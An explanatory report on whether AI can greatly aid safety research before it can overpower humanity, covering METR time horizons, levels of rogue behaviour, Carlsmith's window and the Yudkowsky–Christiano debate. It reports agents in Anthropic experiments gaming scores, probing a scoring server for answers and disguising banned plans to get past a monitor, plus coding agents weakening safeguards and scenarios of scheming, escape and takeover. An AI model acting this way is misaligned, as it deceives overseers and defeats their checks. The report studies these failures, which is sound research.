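# Will AI speed up safety research before it becomes dangerous on its own?

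## What has to be compared, and what do the terms mean?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are building systems that can do research, including research into how to keep AI safe. Many plans for making advanced AI safe hand much of the work to these systems, because people may not solve the problems in time without them. But the progress that makes AI useful for this work also makes it better able to do serious damage that nobody ordered. The plans therefore depend on which of two levels of capability AI reaches first: the level at which it greatly speeds up safety research, or the level at which it can do catastrophic harm on its own.

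If AI reaches the helpful mark first, there is a range of capability in which it can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot" in *AI for AI safety*; this report calls it the "window". If AI improves quickly enough, it can pass through even a wide window in a short time. If AI reaches the dangerous mark first, there is no window, and the plans depend on help from systems that could already overpower humanity.

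### Agents and two kinds of research

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. Engineers build one by connecting a model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to software that lets it run commands, write and test code, and look things up. The software feeds the results back to the model, which then chooses the next step. People may check on the agent often or hardly at all.

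Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, which might be as minor as passing a test by cheating. Safety research includes alignment, as well as work that measures the risks of AI systems and work that makes the world harder for a misaligned system to harm. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks, whatever their aims.

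The two kinds of research require many of the same skills, such as designing an experiment, writing and running the code, and working out whether the result means anything. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. AI may therefore reach the helpful mark sooner, but there may also be less time available, because the same automated researcher can work on the next, more capable model.

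"Greatly speeds up" is vague, too. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how many times faster people work with AI than without it, and the question leaves open how much uplift is enough. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who thinks an intern is enough will say that AI began to greatly speed up safety research in 2026, while someone who thinks safety needs new ideas that only a full researcher could have will choose a later date, perhaps after AI has become dangerous on its own.

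### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how far along the scale AI has come is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

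METR's standard procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

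P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

This number measures task length by how long a person would need. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced insider would often need much less time. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of a given length, not to each task. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. One of the measure's main designers, writing for METR (2026), points out that 50% is too low for some work, which is worth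 automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

Of the November figures, the doubling time deserves more trust than the working-week figure. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis that allows for errors in the human times, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis doesn't settle whether METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

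### Five levels of dangerous behaviour

"Catastrophic harm on its own" is at least as hard to define as "greatly speeds up". Dangerous autonomous behaviour, meaning harmful action that an AI system takes on its own initiative, varies widely in scale. Five levels cover most of what people mean by it.

1. An unauthorised harmful act. An agent does damage that nobody asked for. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).
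2. A small rogue deployment. A rogue deployment, a term that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines, is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Suppose an agent with the job of running experiments starts ten extra copies of itself on idle company machines and labels them as routine jobs.
3. Autonomous replication. An AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. It might rent servers with stolen money and start a new copy whenever somebody shuts one down.
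4. Takeover while still relying on people. AI systems gain lasting control over humanity but still need human hands. They might control governments and armies through threats and bribes while human crews go on running the power stations, because the crews have no safe way to refuse.
5. Survival without people. AI systems have enough machines and industry to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died, which is what the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, means by self-sufficient AI. If a plague killed everyone, robots would go on repairing the grid and making chips.

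The list orders the levels by how independent the AI is of people, from least to most, and not by how many deaths it could cause. One unauthorised act in certain laboratories could kill more people than a thousand self-copying agents that quietly mine cryptocurrency. AI systems also need not pass through the levels in order. Those inside a leading company might gain control of the company, and then of much else, without ever copying themselves to an outside server.

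Much of the disagreement about whether dangerous AI is already here comes from people meaning different levels of danger. METR's report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. METR judged that these agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to find them and shut them down. One reader will take this to mean that AI can already go rogue, and another that it can so far do so only in a way that a determined security team would end. Both are right, though they may think they disagree. Similarly, someone who says that AI poses no mortal threat until it can run its own power stations is talking about whether AI can survive without people, so break-ins by coding agents don't refute that claim.

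The question about the two marks is several questions, some easier than others. Unauthorised harmful acts have already happened, so any future help will come after them. Carlsmith's window closes only when AI can overpower humanity, so smaller harms can occur throughout it. The serious dispute is about when takeover would come relative to that help, and whether AI systems would have to be able to survive without people before they tried it.

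### Ability, inclination and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are what a system can do, motive is what it is inclined to do, and opportunity is what its surroundings let it do. An agent would need all three to copy itself out of the company that built it. It would need the skill to get past network controls and set itself up elsewhere. It would also have to be disposed to try, which a well-aligned system would not be. Finally, it would need access to the files that hold the model, an internet connection, and nobody watching closely enough to cut that connection.

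A capability threshold is a level of ability at which some benefit or danger becomes possible. For harm to occur, an AI system must also be inclined to cause it, and safeguards must fail to prevent it. Crossing a dangerous threshold therefore doesn't mean that disaster will follow. Similarly, a year without harm is weak evidence that AI lacks the ability, because a capable system may not be inclined to cause harm or may be well guarded.

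For takeover, the dangerous mark can move, because whether a system can overpower humanity depends on the defenses it faces. Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot accordingly includes the countermeasures in place. The same model might succeed against a careless company but fail against a careful one. Better monitoring and computer security move the mark further up the scale, which is one of the main things safety research done by AI could achieve.

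Using AI for safety research may also shorten the time before it becomes dangerous on its own. An agent cannot do much of this research without access to code, computing power and other models, and the more work developers hand over, the more opportunity they give it to cause harm. In its spring assessment, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because capabilities were advancing so fast.

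The helpful mark depends on the same three conditions, though people mention this less often. An AI system that could do excellent safety research will not speed up that research if it is inclined to do the work badly, or if its developers use their computing power for something else.

### Why one scale is a simplification

A commenter on *AI for AI safety* said that treating capability as a single dimension is an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model. That seems fair, as long as readers remember where the model fails.

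It breaks because AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, a profile researchers call "jagged". In METR's January note, time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The same note gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model that did well on software tasks, a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The differences are large even within AI research. OpenAI estimated in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded without human help on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, and on 25% of assignments to write the code that runs and serves finished models.

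The gap that matters most here is between work with a checkable answer and work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is itself safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the time horizon on real assignments at an 80% success rate. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41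 times higher.

Even for a single skill, equal gains on the available measures don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) refit METR's data on 228 tasks and found that going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal steps. By the figures in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the horizon of Anthropic's best model went from about five hours to about twelve between two releases ten weeks apart. Lewis observes that if hours measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything before it, which nobody believes. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but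 they are poor at showing by how much.

Ranking models on one test does not settle which mark AI will reach first, even though that question concerns only order and not distance, because the two marks require different abilities. Overpowering humanity would presumably take hacking, deception, persuasion and planning over months. Speeding up safety research takes coding, patience with experiments and judgment about which results to believe. Both require coding and long unsupervised work, so progress in those skills moves AI towards both marks. The skills they do not share decide which mark AI reaches first, and those include judgment and persuasion, which are much harder to test than coding.

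## Could AI greatly help safety research before it can overpower people?

Nobody can yet measure the skills that would determine whether AI can greatly help safety research before it can overpower people, so people have mostly argued about it from general considerations. Carlsmith gives the fullest account of how AI could help in time. He is hopeful about using AI this way, but he doesn't think it is clear that there will be a period when AI can greatly help but can't yet overpower people, or that such a period would last long. He now works at Anthropic, as he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but he writes only for himself.

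Carlsmith compares two things for each AI developer. The capability frontier is the most capable AI the developer has built so far, and the safety range is the range of capability it can handle safely. In his model, disaster comes when the frontier moves outside the safety range, and three "security factors" determine whether that happens. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous the next step in capability would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when that step would be too dangerous.

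AI could strengthen all three. Carlsmith cares most about alignment research, where AI models already grade outputs during training and search transcripts for signs of cheating. But much of his list is work outside AI research. AI could harden the world's software against rogue systems, watch for unauthorised agents, and design quick diagnostics and vaccines against a biological attack. It could also make forecasts, help rival governments agree to slow down, and help design the on-chip monitors that would verify their agreement. Carlsmith notes that AI might become capable of helping with coordination before it can help with alignment research, so there may be several windows of different widths.

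### Two feedback loops

On this account, AI help is urgent because of a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, a developer uses its AI systems to build better ones, which then do the next round of work faster. In the safety loop, people work on the security factors with AI systems that are still safe to use. If that succeeds, they can safely use a more capable system, which does still more for safety. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

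Suppose a developer needs a year of safety work before its next big step in capability, and the step itself used to take a year. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster but people still do the safety work at the old speed, the developer is ready to take the step after about five weeks, with nearly eleven months of safety work left. If AI speeds up the safety work tenfold as well, the developer is no worse off than before. This is why Carlsmith expects disaster if alignment turns out to be fairly hard, nobody slows down much, and safety research still depends on human labour. In his scheme, slowing down also has a drawback, because a developer that stops advancing its capabilities gets no better AI labour to use for safety.

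### What the window requires

Carlsmith sets two conditions for the window. The most advanced AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get them to do it. Any attempt by those systems to disempower humanity must also have no more than a trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures people take.

Neither condition depends on the systems' goals. Even a thoroughly misaligned AI could meet both and do useful work, because any attempt at takeover would fail. The idea is attractive because people could get help with alignment before they had solved it, but the approach depends entirely on the countermeasures.

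Carlsmith thinks that if people have a limited ability to slow AI development, a natural time to use it is when AI can greatly help safety research but can't yet overpower people, because a month then allows much more safety work than a month earlier. He also grants that developers invite scepticism if they race towards dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment.

In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith takes his standard for how good the AI would have to be from Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI. Leike's target is a "minimum viable product" for alignment, meaning AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves, but he now considers that the wrong question, because building a safe expert-level researcher can be no harder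 than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher first and complete the superintelligence with its help. They may also be able to build the researcher but not the superintelligence, in which case they could only reach a safe superintelligence by building the researcher first.

The reasoning is sound, but it only compares how hard two systems are to build. People might be unable to build either one, or might build the research system too late.

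### Beyond the window

Carlsmith doubts that the window lasts until superintelligence. He separates limiting what an AI system can do (option control) from shaping what it tries to do (motivation control). Closing every route to takeover gets harder as systems improve, because spotting a superhuman strategy takes superhuman oversight. If developers keep building more capable systems, they eventually enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to.

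AI can keep helping with safety in this zone only if people can already control its motivations well enough. How much they have to trust those motivations varies a great deal. If takeover would require many AI systems to cooperate on a difficult plan, people need only a little trust. But if one system could easily take over in a dozen ways, its motivations have to keep it from choosing any of them. Carlsmith thinks people arguing about AI risk too often consider only cases like this second one.

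A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that nearly all the ways it lists for AI to help with alignment are forms of option control, which Carlsmith himself expects to fail against superintelligence. People will need a correct theory of how AI minds work by the time AI can overpower them. AI may well be able to propose one, but the commenter did not know whether people could tell it from a subtly wrong one. It is somewhat reassuring that a short theory with many successful predictions leaves little room for a fatal error, whether accidental or planted. Still, a developer could spend all the time before AI can overpower people on improving option control, and be no more prepared to do without it.

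### How the plan could fail

There might be no period when AI can greatly help safety research but can't yet overpower people. If there is one, it might end before developers get much done, and its length would depend on how much AI speeds up capabilities research. Developers might also have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the systems.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also questions whether AI progress will come in separate stages. It predicts continuous, uneven improvement by many developers in many countries, with no "buffer" between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes work. If so, it would be unrealistic to plan for the AI scientist to solve safety while everyone else waits, and safety measures would have to work wherever agents are used, not just inside a few laboratories.

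Capable AI systems might produce little useful safety research for several reasons. Developers may be unable to tell good research from bad, especially when no experiment can settle the question. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples to train on. Making AI good at any particular job also takes tedious work specific to that job, which developers may not do.

AI systems might also sabotage safety research deliberately. Researchers call a system a schemer if it hides its aims and works against its developers to gain power. A schemer might do safety research badly while doing capabilities research well, or pretend it couldn't do safety research at all. In the follow-up, Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first systems able to do expert alignment research won't be schemers. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were schemers, and the first systems with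 this ability may resemble those models if they come soon. If they do scheme, developers might detect it and train it away. Otherwise, developers could accept only work they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith calls this option scary and would use it only until developers had a system they could trust.

Companies may also spend too little on the work. In 2023 OpenAI announced its "superalignment" plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls the plan very underspecified. In Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, a former member of the team wrote that existing techniques would not work on superhuman systems but was optimistic that researchers would muddle through. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. *‘AI safety’ tag*,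 an index of links on the website gwern.net, lists reports from 2024 that the company never delivered it, along with news of departures from the team. This suggests that a company in a commercial race might make poor use of a window for AI-assisted safety research, though it doesn't bear on whether such a window exists.

### Does the scheme describe AI or the debate about it?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disliked the essay when it came out and later worked out why. In a comment, he wrote that Carlsmith's categories are a good way to sort the worries people express about using AI for safety, but that those worries depend mostly on social dynamics and only loosely on how future AI systems will behave. His chief example was the part of the essay that asks about the main "objections" to the plan instead of the main ways it might fail.

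Carlsmith accepted that he risked relying too heavily on the existing debate, and agreed that asking about failures is generally better. He also pointed out that the complaint was about word choice, and asked what the passage had missed or got wrong, but the exchange on that point ends with his question.

Wentworth's criticisms of the scheme itself are stronger. "Safety range" could mean the most capable AI a company could run safely if it did everything right, which in his view no company of more than about ten people ever does in a new field. It could also mean the most capable AI the company could run safely given its actual competence. The gap between the two may be very large. Each developer also has its own range and its own frontier, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay in the series had mentioned many of these complications and that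 he had chosen to keep things simple. But the case against the window starts from the fact that there are many developers, so that complication is too important to leave out.

### The case that alignment has to come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment. He set out his case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

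If a careful company builds an AI system that is safe because it is weak, the system won't protect anyone for long. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, and one of them will build something stronger and less safe. So the careful company must use its AI for what he calls a pivotal act, which stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

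Yudkowsky argues that no weak AI could perform such an act. People can't do it now without AI, because those who would resist are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to work out something that people could not, so people could not check its plan using their own knowledge of the world. He says that an AI system whose plan people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than humans in that domain.

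If that is right, the first system powerful enough to save the world is also powerful enough to end it. Developers would have to get its alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They can study weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to be absent from those. A weak system has no real chance of overthrowing its developers, so they can't observe what it would do if it had one.

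Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The same reasoning applies to AI that does safety research. An AI able to solve alignment would have to understand minds, deception and computer systems so well that it could probably defeat the people running it. So people need to align it before they can safely ask it how to align AI. Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted by Carlsmith, say that plans relying on AI help contain an "ordering error", because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They complain that these plans assume alignment gets solved at some point without explaining how.

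Some sceptics also argue that alignment research is technically so close to the rest of AI research that AI may become better than people at both at about the same time. Capabilities would then advance rapidly before AI had done much alignment research. MIRI's statement *The Problem* (2025) supports a premise of this argument, that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

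If AI can't do alignment research safely, people have to do it, but as of early 2024 MIRI's leaders did not think people could do it at their present level of ability either. They wanted humanity to make people smarter first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Carlsmith points out that this would probably need something like a sustained global pause in AI development.

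### Many small contributions

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI may well disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that there may be little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He also agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

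Christiano denies that researchers must go into that attempt without having learned from failures. They can build small-scale versions of alignment problems and experiment on them. He answers the worry that a deceptive AI would hide all its other faults by saying that people can study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, they die whether or not the AI has other faults. If they do solve it, they can see the other faults and work on them.

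The larger disagreement is over the pivotal act, which Christiano considers a misguided idea. He argues that aligned AI systems can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that a rogue system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Enough contributions like these could greatly reduce the danger without any one of them being decisive, and none requires an AI that could burn all the GPUs.

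Christiano expected AI to make small contributions to alignment research, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing fixes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He expected impressive projects to come from AI systems trained on small tasks with quick feedback, which would then work together in large teams that at first included many people. He didn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until it was ready to attack, because training rewards impressive performance and selects against systems that hold back. He also thought people could check the results, since verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

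Christiano originally wrote that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world. When a commenter doubted this, he agreed that he was wrong, because systems that are still worse than people in many ways would probably leave people with plenty to add. He still thought that AI's contribution before that point could be large compared with the human one.

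### What each side needs to be true

Both sides can be right about more than they seem to be. Let H be the level of capability at which AI greatly speeds up safety research, D the level at which it could overpower humanity, and S the level at which it could solve alignment without people. The case for alignment first supports D ≤ S, since anything that could solve the whole problem alone could probably also take over. In the follow-up, Carlsmith argues that AI able to escape human control could probably do expert alignment research too, which supports H ≤ D. The two claims fit together:

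H ≤ D ≤ S

There is a window for AI to help with safety research if the helpful level, H, is strictly below the dangerous level, D, but neither claim establishes that. Carlsmith's claim is also the less well supported of the two. He argues partly that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, presumably so that its successors shared its aims. But it might seize power through hacking and threats and leave alignment for later. Carlsmith acknowledges elsewhere that AI could reach the dangerous level before the helpful one.

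If there is a gap between H and D, the question is whether AI can do enough work in that gap to make it safe to go past D. Even some researchers who want to use untrusted AI for safety research agree that an AI fully in charge of that research could take over, almost by definition. They hope to get a lot of help from AI before anyone has to give it that much control.

The no-window view holds in practice only if the work done in the gap is nearly worthless, as it would be if alignment depended on an insight that people couldn't reach or check in pieces. Yudkowsky is confident that the problem is about that hard. Christiano thinks this confidence comes largely from Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it, and answers that society has put very little total effort into alignment, so nobody really knows how hard it is.

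Yudkowsky's point about rivals is harder to dismiss, and Christiano's reply to the pivotal act is weakest here. Suppose AI doubles the pace of safety research at a careful company, but a careless company ignores the results and destroys the world just as soon as it would have otherwise. Small contributions prevent this only if other developers adopt them, governments impose them, or they make the world hard for any AI to attack. Christiano thinks ordinary policy has a better chance than a company trying to seize overwhelming power, an attempt governments would rightly see as a threat to their existence. But he also thinks there is a good chance the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed on the danger, and covid made him more pessimistic.

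The hopeful case and the reply to the "ordering error" both depend on enough of alignment research being work that people can check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an expert-level AI alignment researcher mainly takes a lot of experimental work of the kind people already do. People needn't first settle the deep conceptual questions about alignment, just as they needn't do a lot of physics to build an AI that does physics. AI could do much of the experimental work, because experiments show whether the work is any good, and some of it would go into better ways of checking everything else. But if building a trustworthy AI researcher takes a conceptual breakthrough that no experiment can confirm, the plan becomes circular again, and Leahy and colleagues are right.

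So far, events fit Christiano's expectation that help would come gradually and early. OpenAI has its automated intern, yet the agents METR assessed in spring 2026 could not have made even a small rogue deployment highly robust. This is evidence against the view that AI would be useless for safety until it was lethal. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he allowed that weak systems could do "cool" things but denied that those things would save anyone.

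The two camps have moved closer in places. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that a world on the verge of superintelligence would differ from today's because it would already have roughly human-level AI to help. A co-author of the statement replied that the two of them agreed on most major points, including that research on controlling AI is important and more likely to work if progress is slow. The co-author thought they also agreed that the effort might be too fast and sloppy to save anyone, but was more pessimistic about it. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the main difficulty would be stopping at AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

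## How much safety research can AI do today, and can anyone check it?

In 2026, Anthropic twice tested Carlsmith's hope that AI can do the experimental part of alignment research. Teams of agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Both times, the agents outscored the human researchers, and some agents cheated.

### The April experiment

The first experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. If AI becomes smarter than people, they will similarly have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the AI. Ideally, the larger model learns the intended task without copying its teacher's mistakes.

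Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a student about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let W be the teacher's score on the task, S the student's score after learning from the teacher, and C the score the student reaches when it learns from the correct answers instead. Then

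PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student could reach 80% when trained on correct answers, and a new method gets it to 75%, then the method has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Then they gave the problem to nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and they all shared a forum for findings and a code store. The agents did not have the correct answers, so they sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per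 agent-hour.

The agents worked best with very little guidance. Starting each one in a different, vaguely described direction, such as looking at the model's internals or reweighting the data, helped a lot. Without that, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost triple the human score. A fixed workflow made the results worse because it rushed agents into full experiments before they had run cheap tests of their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's shorter account, suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work.

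The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates how much better the agents were. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Their results on new tasks are a fairer measure. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse.

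The researchers also tried one of the leading methods in the real training system for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from the strong model's own opinion, and corrects the doubtful ones. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's opinions were too weak to correct much, and suspect that they elicited them poorly. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its shorter account, but its PGR in the full report is 0.78, well below the best. One trial of one method is weak evidence about whether the others would transfer.

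### How the agents gamed the score

On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and skipped the teacher. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which of those groups contained more mistakes. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next round.

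Some agents cheated by using their test score to work out the answers. They found the five questions they were least sure about, changed one prediction while leaving the rest alone, and checked whether the score went up.

The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries involved. But the usual check for shortcuts, testing a method on data from a different source, failed on maths and coding because the shortcuts worked on that data too. The researchers recognised the cheating because they knew what the exercise was for, and they couldn't have identified it from an automatic score.

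### The August experiment

The second experiment was larger and closer to how companies train a model to behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour. The first version of the study had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), but the narrower one fits the results better. For each failure, the first version reports what share of the "safety gap" the best method closed, where the gap is the distance between the untreated model's score and a perfect score.

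| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick | 67% |
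| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
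| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the current rankings, chose a method, and explained it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agent shared the result with the others and started again.

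Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark the program calculated the share of the gap closed,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and 1 is a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is about 32%. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall. This makes it hard to win by specialising in one test. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

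For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

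But the people got only one attempt and never saw how their ideas scored. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the human ideas closed 20%. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They envision people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining those methods.

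Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference, but all of them had read the human literature, so even those that started without a researcher's idea could draw on human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. In a single sycophancy run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with it. The agents may be much less help with a failure that nobody has written about.

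The methods did work on tests the agents had not seen. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The best methods reduced nearly all of the failures when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system converses with another to provoke misbehaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

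Cheating was rarer than the April results might have suggested, partly because the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitor, itself Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because this model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

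### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can only measure a failure that somebody has noticed and worked out how to test. Chen and colleagues point out that new failures may appear first in the most advanced models, and that some failures too minor to test for today could be dangerous in more capable systems. Others may emerge only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Researchers would then learn much more slowly how to fix them, while capabilities research might still get quick feedback.

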